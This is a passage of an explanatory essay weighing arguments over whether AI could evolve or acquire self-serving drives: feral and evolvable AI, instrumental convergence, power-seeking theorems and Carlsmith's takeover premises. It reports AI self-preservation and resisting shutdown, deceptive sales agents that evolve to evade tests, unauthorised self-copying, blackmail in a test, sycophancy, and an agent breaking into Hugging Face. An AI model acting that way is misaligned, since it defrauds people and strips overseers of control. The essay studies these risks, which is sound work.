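Boudry and Friederich answer that markets often reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and flying has become much safer over the decades. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 and exposed serious security lapses, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards. Hendrycks also cites aviation, where deaths in US commercial flying fell by 95%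 in twenty years, but he uses it to argue for regulating AI in the same way. So the two sides agree that competition can produce safe technology when customers care about safety and regulators oversee the industry.

A plane crash makes the news and kills the airline's own customers, whereas a misleading AI sales agent harms people other than the company that bought it, and a pensioner who overpays for insurance may never find out. Boudry and Friederich grant two other differences between AI and airlines. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to foresee every way it can fail, and nobody fully understands how the models work. They reply to the second point that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity, although potato breeding did sometimes produce poisonous plants. A poisonous potato is easier to detect than a misleading sales agent, because people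 who eat one quickly learn that something is wrong.

Borrowing between companies may also be less reassuring than they suggest. They are right that it makes AI evolution less like that of animals, which inherit traits almost entirely from their parents. But they also note that bacteria commonly pass genes sideways to one another, which is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads. A profitable trick for misleading customers could likewise pass from one company's agents to another's.

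Boudry and Friederich argue that it is circular to suggest that AI systems might hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. A system that conceals selfish aims must already have them, so concealment cannot explain where they came from. For selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever noticing and responding, and they see no good reason to expect that. The worked example also leaves the origin of the behavior unexplained, since it begins with 1% of the copies already misleading people. But flawed rewards can produce the first few such copies without any selfish aims, much as a system learned to go in circles in the boat-racing game.

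Boudry and Friederich's reassurance no longer holds if people lose control of how AI systems are copied. An animal goes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates again, and AI would go feral if it copied itself and competed for computing power and money without human supervision. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, which would avoid the danger of blind selection but might not benefit people.

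An AI system that escaped and went feral would keep the traits its developers had trained into it. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication often makes organisms less able to thrive there, yet many manage it. One of Boudry's readers has pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. After escaping, an agent trained to be honest would behave very differently from one trained to make sales by any means.

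### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels compared AI to an invasive species in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They studied "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components and ways of learning can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

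This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current research is moving toward AI systems that evolve in a fully Darwinian way, though unlike Hendrycks, they do not claim that AI systems already do. They also argue that once selfish copying begins, it reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

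One example is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. He put a short self-copying program into a block of computer memory. Small random errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processing time. The original program had 80 instructions, but programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the ability to copy themselves. These parasites reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions, and they multiplied quickly because they were so short. Later, some of the hosts became resistant, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites.

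The parasites that appeared in Tierra were programs of about 45 instructions, too simple to intend to cheat anyone. They spread because using a neighbour's instructions took fewer resources than carrying their own, so they left more copies. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that digital evolution produces deception and arms races much like those in biology, but stresses that researchers isolate such experiments from the outside world. Tierra's rules also made parasitism easy, because any program could run its neighbours' instructions. Most computers on the internet have defences against strangers who try to do this, though some of those defences are weak.

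An organism can exploit a more complex one without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and his co-authors conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

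They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI would favour the systems best able to escape it. Antibiotics similarly kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and pesticides have the same effect on insects.

For example, suppose developers withdraw 10% of the misleading sales agents each round, enough to make them dwindle. Then a new version appears that the test catches only 2% of the time. Compared with honest copies, the old version shrinks by 5.5% a round while the new one grows by 2.9%. After enough rounds, nearly all the misleading agents still in use are the kind the test rarely catches. Making the same test stricter would only remove the old version sooner, so developers would need a different test that catches the new one.

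Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not find the comparison with farm animals reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. The three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". Developers could apply such control to future systems, but it is already too late for models whose weights anyone can download.

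### Boudry's answers

Boudry takes evolution more seriously than most sceptics of AI risk do. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he says it is strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to natural selection, a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He disagrees about how close AI is to that kind of selection. He also published a short version of his argument as a letter in PNAS.

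One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and his co-authors describe as edging towards an ecosystem. It picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and keeps the result if it does well on tests of programming skill. Boudry points out that people chose those tests, so people still decide what counts as success. That makes it a breeding programme, but breeders do not always get what they meant to select for. Regulators chose the emissions tests for Volkswagen's cars, for example, but the company programmed some cars to pass the tests while polluting more on the road.

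Müller and his co-authors object that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. A developer may choose a docile model, and a social media platform may then pick the version that keeps people scrolling longest. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers developed crop varieties without a central plan, and dog breeders bred for many different traits. He thinks this variety of aims makes AI systems less likely to all become selfish in the same way.

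That is a reasonable answer to the fear that one dominant type of AI will take over. It does little to address the danger of agents bred for fraud, because one successful line of them is enough to do harm. Boudry agrees that bad actors could breed harmful systems, and he compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He blames such harm on human greed and objects to calling the product selfish. He is right about who is responsible, but such an agent still preys on people.

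Boudry answers the point about intelligence with the example of chess computers. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best human players, but they have become no harder to control. The example refutes the claim that greater ability always weakens control. It is weaker evidence about general agents, because a chess program has no information about the people who run it. Boudry and Friederich expect companies to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more useful. They agree that a selfish system with that understanding would try to subvert its own domestication.

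He also says selection already works in people's favour. Developers retrain models that behave badly, and companies compete to offer models that score better on tests of good behaviour. He admits the same pressure has made models sycophantic. Sycophancy is a mild fault, but it fits Hendrycks's prediction that users will reward systems for telling them what they want to hear.

### The contest with computer viruses

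Boudry expects that self-copying AI will get loose at some point, by accident or because somebody releases it, and that it will be very hard to eradicate. But he does not expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses have circulated since the 1980s, and some change their own code to avoid detection, yet antivirus companies have always caught up before every computer was infected. Boudry calls this a natural experiment in self-propagating software. He expects a similar contest with feral AI, in which obedient AI systems would help to track it down.

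Computer viruses provide little evidence about software that improves itself, because people write nearly all the improvements to them. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, since viruses copy themselves but have no source of mutations. Viruses do show that defenders can keep up with human programmers using self-copying code, which is encouraging. But Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, since it could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself on purpose.

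Boudry's other reason for calm is that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. A parasite that destroyed its only host would die out too. In Tierra, the short parasites could multiply only near hosts whose instructions they could use. An AI system that relied on people for electricity and chips would face a similar limit.

The rule has important exceptions. The brown tree snake is one, because it could live on other prey when Guam's birds ran out. Boudry mentions the large animals of the Ice Age as well, but he considers them a special case because clever hunters with tools met large and not very clever prey. Feral AI, he argues, would have to compete with well-behaved AI. His argument therefore depends on the well-behaved systems being at least as capable as the feral ones.

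A parasite can also do great harm without wiping out its hosts. Smallpox never threatened to wipe out humanity, but it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that viruses often become less deadly over time. But nobody can count on that, according to an earlier correction to his own work, because natural selection favours viruses that spread easily, whether or not they do much harm. Parasitic AI that skimmed a little money from millions of bank accounts could last for years because its victims would still be able to pay.

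### How much precaution?

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour will miss rare disasters. A simple calculation supports the point about tests. If an agent does something terrible in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. At a hundred million conversations a day, the agent will do it about a hundred times daily.

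Boudry replies that until recently all breeders worked this way, choosing dogs by their looks and behavior without knowing anything about the genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misses a rare fault ends up with one dangerous dog, while an AI system with such a fault can be copied exactly a million times.

Müller and colleagues also say that current models have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, which is not yet evolution but could lead to it. They think that deceptive systems could use their influence over people to gain the ability to copy themselves, though Boudry denies that today's models deceive anyone for selfish ends. The two sides also disagree about a comparison with Covid. The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long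 time, and that AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which animal diseases reach people were already known, and that better regulation might have blocked them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes.

Their main disagreement is about how to act when experts cannot agree on the danger. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

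Boudry answers that refusing a technology also harms people. In his view, exaggerated fear of radiation held back nuclear power and left people breathing smoke from fossil fuels, which caused tens of thousands of early deaths. Opposition to Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to provide vitamin A, left children to go blind. When Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, they overlooked that Covid caused far more clots.

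These examples count against preparing only for the worst case, but less against the Rio Declaration, which asks for "cost-effective" measures and so already requires some weighing of costs. Boudry does not reject precaution altogether. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle who accepts a narrower version for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible.

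In practice the two sides agree more than their letters suggest. Boudry supports the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Such a ban would be very different from halting nuclear power or withdrawing a vaccine, because most of what people want from AI does not require agents that copy themselves without permission.

A ban needs a way of telling which agents it covers. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, researchers in India, took up this problem in PNAS eight days after the authors' reply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators should ask of any system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

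- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code carry over from one version to the next.
- Something changes them along the way, such as retraining or merging models.
- Rewards, sales or success at avoiding detection favour some versions over others.
- The system can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or an organisation's own procedures.

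This list covers variation, heredity and differential fitness in terms an engineer could check. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record each agent's lineage and ensure that they can revoke any version they release. They want no agent to be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

Pedigrees would make detection far more effective. If an inspector caught one misleading sales agent, its developer could trace and withdraw all its relatives, including those that had passed every test. But this would work only if developers kept the records, and a criminal who modified a downloaded model would have no reason to keep them. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, yet most of the limits they propose are yes-or-no rules. They do not say how many exploitative agents inspectors would have to catch to keep the rest from spreading.

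## Why do critics say such systems would have no hostile intent?

Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to seek dominance only if they compete for many generations outside human control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had argued more broadly that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, helps an animal survive but doesn't make it want to rule over others. On their account, people link intelligence with domination because clever individuals among our primate ancestors gained rank and left more offspring. They argued that no AI system has had to survive in that way, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

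Zador and LeCun concluded from examples of other clever animals that dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance either, but males of both species fight over females.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, but he attributes this to the brain circuits of one species of primate. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book, compares the fear of an AI takeover to a worry that jet planes, because they can outfly eagles, will swoop down and carry off cattle.

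Critics argue that AI systems would lack hostile drives because they did not evolve. This is a strong objection, since intelligence alone gives a machine no reason to want people harmed. But it shows only that evolution is one source of such drives. A machine can get a trait that evolved in animals by another route, as jets got wings from engineers.

### Learning drives from people

Language models learn human behaviour from text, whereas engineers built jets without copying how eagles behave. Most of the people who wrote that text wanted to stay alive, keep their jobs and get the better of their rivals. A model can learn these patterns of ambition and self-defence and reproduce them when a situation resembles the ones in its training text. The technologist Eric Drexler, himself a critic of takeover stories, calls this the "mimicry channel" in *The Resource Frame* (2026). A model that resorts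 to blackmail in a test may therefore be continuing a kind of story it learned in training.

Drexler thinks a learned pattern of self-preservation differs in an important way from an animal's will to live. Everything about an animal is organised around survival, whereas the learned pattern appears only in some contexts and developers can modify it. That difference matters less to people who encounter the behaviour before developers have fixed it.

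Rewarding success could also produce domineering behaviour. Zador and LeCun note that male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate, so the fighting depends on the reward for it. If developers reward agents for winning negotiations, training may strengthen bullying tactics that work, even though the agents have no testosterone.

Drexler replies that reward in training is nothing like food for an animal. Winning a game changes a program's weights, but it does not make the program crave a reward or want another game. This is a good reason to doubt that training creates a general desire for power, though the program could still play aggressively within the game.

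In a 2019 online discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun also argued that people can correct a machine's goals. Russell had objected that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. LeCun answered that drives that only serve another goal are much weaker than built-in ones. He added that engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and schooling influence human goals only from outside.

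LeCun and Russell then argued about Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks, which he took as evidence that people can change a bad objective when problems appear. Russell took this as evidence that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, and the danger depends on how much harm a system does before someone corrects it. Bengio thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

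LeCun's confidence that developers can rewrite an AI's objectives applies less well to modern language models than to the systems he probably had in mind. Developers can change the reward and retrain a model, but they cannot directly read what goals it has learned.

### Goals without a stake

Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes confusion. An animal's goals are drives that it cannot give up, that hold in every situation and that belong to a self it tries to preserve. A computer program's goals are narrow, depend on context and do not belong to a self. A fox that moves to another field is still hungry, but a program that has finished sorting invoices does not keep trying to sort them during its next job. Because people use one word for both, they easily infer from "the system has a goal" that "the system will fight to keep it".

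Boudry makes a similar point about deception. In biology, to deceive is to send false information that helps the sender survive or reproduce at someone else's expense. The sender need not know it is doing this. A moth doesn't know that its wings mislead predators, but moths that mislead more predators leave more offspring. A language model in use gets no comparable benefit, because its future does not depend on whether the user believes it. Boudry concludes that models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that professes undying love shows only the appearance of romance.

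His definition suits biologists, but it leaves out what matters to the person deceived. A widower who sends his savings to a chatbot posing as an admirer loses the same amount whether or not the chatbot had anything to gain. It matters more to him whether its false statements are random or adapt to him. Random errors are fairly easy to catch, but a system that produces a new excuse whenever he grows suspicious is behaving adversarially, even if it isn't conscious. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

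Models may also come closer to having a stake than he allows. His test is whether successful deception leads to more copies of the deceiver. As he says, deception in a single conversation usually doesn't. But training can reinforce answers that mislead the people rating them, and a company may keep copying the misleading sales agent because it sells well.

### No lasting self

Drexler argues that people picture advanced AI as a creature when they would do better to picture it as a resource, a pool of abilities that they can combine and direct. He first published this objection in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, then revised and renamed it two months later.

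An organism has to keep itself going, because a dead one leaves no further offspring. Developers do not select whole AI systems for staying alive. They select weights, designs and training methods for doing useful work. Several things that an organism must do are therefore optional for AI:

- Reproduction: people can copy a system from outside.
- Growth and learning: people can update it from outside.
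- Continuity: people can start a system when they need it and end it afterwards.
- Acting on the world: a system can answer without ever starting anything.

Many AI products are also "compound systems", in which software calls on several models for different parts of a job. A travel assistant might use one model to read emails, another to compare flights and a third to fill in the booking form, and each stops when its part is done. Learning need not create an individual either, because thousands of copies can pool their experience in a shared update that keeps the knowledge after those copies are gone.

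*Book Review*, an article on the blog Slate Star Codex about Drexler's earlier work, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns, but it would still be a translation app. Drexler thinks people could organise even enormous projects by dividing the work among different models. Some models would draft plans, people would choose among them, other models would carry out tasks with limited authority and budgets, and others would check the results.

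But something can pursue an aim for a long time even if none of its parts last. A company can carry on a lawsuit for thirty years after everyone who started it has retired, because each new lawyer reads the file. An agent with memory can work the same way, with each run of the model reading the notes the last one left. The Hugging Face break-in may have lasted much longer than the parts that carried it out. One of Boudry's readers says that the agents used a swarm of short-lived computing environments and moved their control channel between public services over a weekend.

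Another reader argues that agents with fairly coherent identities and long-lasting goals will arrive soon, because the length of the tasks they can manage doubles about every seven months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in just under two years. Drexler agrees that long tasks call for lasting memory and skills, but he sees no use for a self that wants to preserve itself. Memory does not create such a self, though it does allow an unwanted aim to survive from one run to the next if an earlier run has written it into the notes.

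Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and that some already do. He calls this "contingent agency" because it comes from particular choices, such as rewarding a system for acting in an environment, designing it to maintain a goal, or letting a business use it to maximise profit. Developers and governments can change these choices, whereas a drive inherent in intelligence would be much harder to counter.

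Drexler also argues that the burden of proof favours him, because the other side must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he need only show that some designs remain steerable. This argument works against anyone who thinks danger follows from intelligence alone. But the case for predatory AI requires only that some widely released agents exploit people. A safe design does not prevent that unless people choose it, and they may have reasons to choose something else. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists the circumstances in which people would want agents among the topics he says little about.

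### The machine that waits

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, thinks a superintelligent AI would "sit there waiting for some input from us". In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), he uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told its system to pursue advanced exploitation for a test. Once out, the system finished the task, reported its results and did nothing else.

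The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reaches the same conclusion from the theory of computation in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He thinks of any computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed list of simple instructions. Such a machine can behave in extremely complicated ways, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine from any program's code whether what it computes has some property of interest. Fortnow warns against mistaking our inability to understand a program for evidence that it has desires. Like Kaplan, he worries more about what people will do with AI.

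Fortnow is right that a system can be complex without wanting anything. But some of his readers asked whether brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. If they don't, a system can follow simple rules at the lowest level and still have something like goals at a higher one. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can use his to take a vow of celibacy. So saying that a model "only predicts text" describes how developers trained it, not necessarily what it learned to do.

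Rice's theorem also shows that there is no general way to work out from a program's code what it will do, so knowing that a program only follows instructions is no assurance that the results will be harmless.

The point about waiting is true of a chatbot between questions, but people buy agents to do work without being asked for each step. A shopkeeper can tell an agent to keep the shop profitable and set a timer to restart it every morning, so that it no longer waits for requests. LeCun told Russell that once a robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself and you can turn it off. This answer works for fetching coffee because that job ends, but keeping a shop profitable has no clear end.

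Kaplan would blame any resulting harm on whoever gave the order, and call any departure from that person's intentions a bug. Both descriptions may be fair. In the OpenAI test, people supplied the task and removed the safeguards. But by Kaplan's own account, the system itself reasoned that Hugging Face might hold programs useful for the task, and found a way to get at them through flaws in both companies' software.

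### Does finishing a long task require wanting?

In 2023 Nate Soares argued that an AI system's ability to complete long tasks and its tendency to "want" things are almost the same fact. He reasoned that a large real-world project runs into surprises that no plan can cover in advance. An agent that drifted toward something else at each surprise would never finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep steering back toward the same result. Soares uses "want" to mean only this steering and makes no claim about feelings. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

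Soares and Yudkowsky treat such wanting as a matter of degree in *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the book Fortnow was criticising, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A thermostat has very little, because if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. A digger wasp has somewhat more. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He did this forty times, and she responded the same way each time. A wasp in another colony gave up the routine after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Soares and Yudkowsky think evolution kept adding this sort of flexibility because it worked in more situations.

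If they are right, the lack of an evolutionary past is less reassuring than Zador and LeCun suggest, since training for success on hard tasks could favour persistence for the same practical reason. But people want an agent to persist at a task they have chosen. Soares's worry depends on a further claim, that the agent may end up pursuing a target nobody chose. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to leave descendants, yet humans invented birth control. An agent that is very good at overcoming obstacles but has the wrong target might treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

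The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that this argument uses "want" in two senses. Suppose a system is excellent at identifying which action would produce the most of some result. Its user can ask about profits today and polio vaccination tomorrow, and it will answer each equally well. If that counts as wanting, the user can change what the system wants by typing a different question. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system having aims that people cannot set or test. Christiano said Soares's definition does not show that a question-answering system would have such aims.

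Another critic added that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop an opponent from overturning the board. Those who side with Soares reply that one should look at the whole agent, because the software that keeps prompting the model for the next step makes the combination persistent even if the model is indifferent to the goal.

People can replace an agent's target if it is stored in the instructions, but if training has fixed it in the weights, the agent may pursue the same aim under many different instructions. Everyday use supports Christiano so far, because a user who moves an agent from invoices to translation normally gets a translation. But Soares would expect trouble mainly from agents that take on much harder problems than those in their training, and everyday use provides little evidence about them.

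### The intentional stance

Soares's way of defining wanting by behaviour resembles a method that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move, and distinguished three approaches:

- From the physical stance, the player works out what the electrical signals in the machine will do. This is possible in principle and hopeless in practice.
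- From the design stance, the player works through the program and assumes that every part functions as intended. People do this when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set.
- From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain information, aims at checkmate and will make the most sensible move.

The best chess computers of 1971 were already so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program. A player's best hope of beating one was to treat it as a rational opponent. Dennett remarked that anyone could refuse to do this, but would then be checkmated.

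In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and assuming it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. He found that this method works for people, for clams and, in a small way, for thermostats. He argued that anything whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that this type of view, which philosophers call interpretationism, differs sharply from views on which beliefs and desires require consciousness.

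Some critics say that predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it isn't enough to show that it has them. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that language models contain no beliefs or feelings, and that the human instinct to see a mind in anything that converses makes them dangerous. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines the models' internals and argues that they meet key conditions for representing the world under several philosophical theories. The warning about instinct is sensible whichever side is right. Someone may be using the intentional stance well when she predicts that her AI companion will flatter her, but she is using it badly if she predicts that it will miss her.

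The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts about AI, defends the stance in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, noting that people inside the leading AI companies routinely talk about models' motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Krier, who works at Google, had questioned the assumption that advanced AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that it expects many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this reply misses Krier's doubt about whether any one system has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent.

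The stance is also harder to apply to AI than to animals. Dennett thought it would work even for strange creatures on a distant planet if natural selection had shaped them, because an observer could assume that they wanted what helped them survive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. Because we know that dogs want food, we can tell from the dog's movements where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. In ordinary conversation, a model also does almost nothing except produce words, so observers cannot check those words against its other actions. Since AI systems have no evolutionary past, there is one less reason to expect them to have a survival drive, but observers also lack the best clue to what the systems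 will do instead.

### Words and predictions

Some of these disputes are only about words. Dennett pointed out that a chess player makes the same predictions about a computer whether they speak of its "goal-specifications" or its desires. Similarly, a user who believes a model's false statement is misled whether we call it "deception" or "the appearance of deception". Bau (2026) uses "wanting" differently, to mean the authority to decide what matters. A houseplant wants sunlight in the ordinary sense, but it has no such authority. An AI system might want nothing in Bau's sense and still be very hard to stop.

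Other disputes lead to different expectations, which experiments could check:

| Situation | If the critics are right | If Soares is right about very capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| A user replaces one task with another | The agent drops the old aim | Some aim persists across tasks |
| The agent finishes its task | It waits for more input | It may go on pursuing something nobody asked for |
| Someone tries to stop it halfway | It stops, unless its training or the setting prompts resistance | It treats the attempt as an obstacle |
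| Developers train it not to protect itself | The behaviour largely goes away | The behaviour may return when the agent faces harder problems |

Even an agent that behaved as Soares fears in all four situations might have no wish to hurt anyone. An experimenter could look for hostile intent by giving an agent two equally easy ways to finish a task, one of which injures somebody, and seeing whether it keeps choosing the harmful way.

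## Could a system without hostile drives still work against people?

An agent with no desire to hurt anyone might still choose a harmful way to finish a task whenever that way worked better. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

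Omohundro's argument assumes only that the chess-playing robot, however it is built, chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some, and its goal gives no weight to the people who lose out. It also has a reason to protect the goal itself. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist turns a book-loving agent into one that wants to burn books, and the agent would then work against everything it used to pursue.

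Omohundro called these tendencies drives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated them as the thesis of instrumental convergence, listing five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both are true, people can predict some of the steps a very intelligent machine will take toward its final goal even if they don't know what that goal is.

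Russell gave a simple numerical example in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off, the robot succeeds 99% of the time without using the button and every time if it does, so its best plan is to press it. Russell stressed that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power" to do this.

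The robot presses the button however small the chance, but only because its designer gave the person's welfare no weight. If pressing carried a penalty worth 5% of the value of a coffee, the robot would leave the person alone. A designer can easily add that penalty for a button they have thought of. But a robot in a real office has many ways to keep people away from the switch, such as locking a door or reporting that the coffee is nearly ready, and the designer would need to penalise each one or find a general rule that covers them all.

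### From one robot to most goals

Omohundro and Russell chose chess and coffee as examples. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about whether the same holds for most goals.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let someone switch it off at once or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. If we draw a value for each of the four outcomes at random from the same range, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, staying on would be best 99 times in 100.

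The theorem doesn't require random values; any fixed set of numbers will do. For example, an agent that assigns 10 to being off and 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C should let people switch it off. But there are 24 ways to distribute those four numbers among the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to A, B or C. Turner and colleagues compare goals by counting rearrangements like these.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the value an agent could secure from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent that is off gets 0.5 on average, while one that can still choose the best of three outcomes gets 0.75. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where a ghost that catches the player ends the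 game. If we replace only the scoring with an arbitrary one, avoiding the ghost will usually still be best, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The agent always acts in the best possible way for its goal.
- Its world has a finite number of states, and it can observe all of them.
- It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so delays cost it nothing.
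- Every rearrangement of the values counts equally, although developers would choose some far more often than others.

Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also note that trained systems rarely act optimally and often see only part of their surroundings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the mathematics to agents that fall short of the optimal policy by a limited amount.

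An optimal agent will not always take the more powerful position. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one move keeps three final outcomes open, while another is a shortcut to two of them. The first move gives more power, but the shortcut is best two thirds of the time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Several other things would have to happen before an AI system's reason to stay switched on led to a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets these out as a series of premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. All of them concern the period up to 2070.

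1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will represent accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look attractive to deploy.
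4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, while calling his estimate highly unstable. Even if each premise had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be only about 5%.

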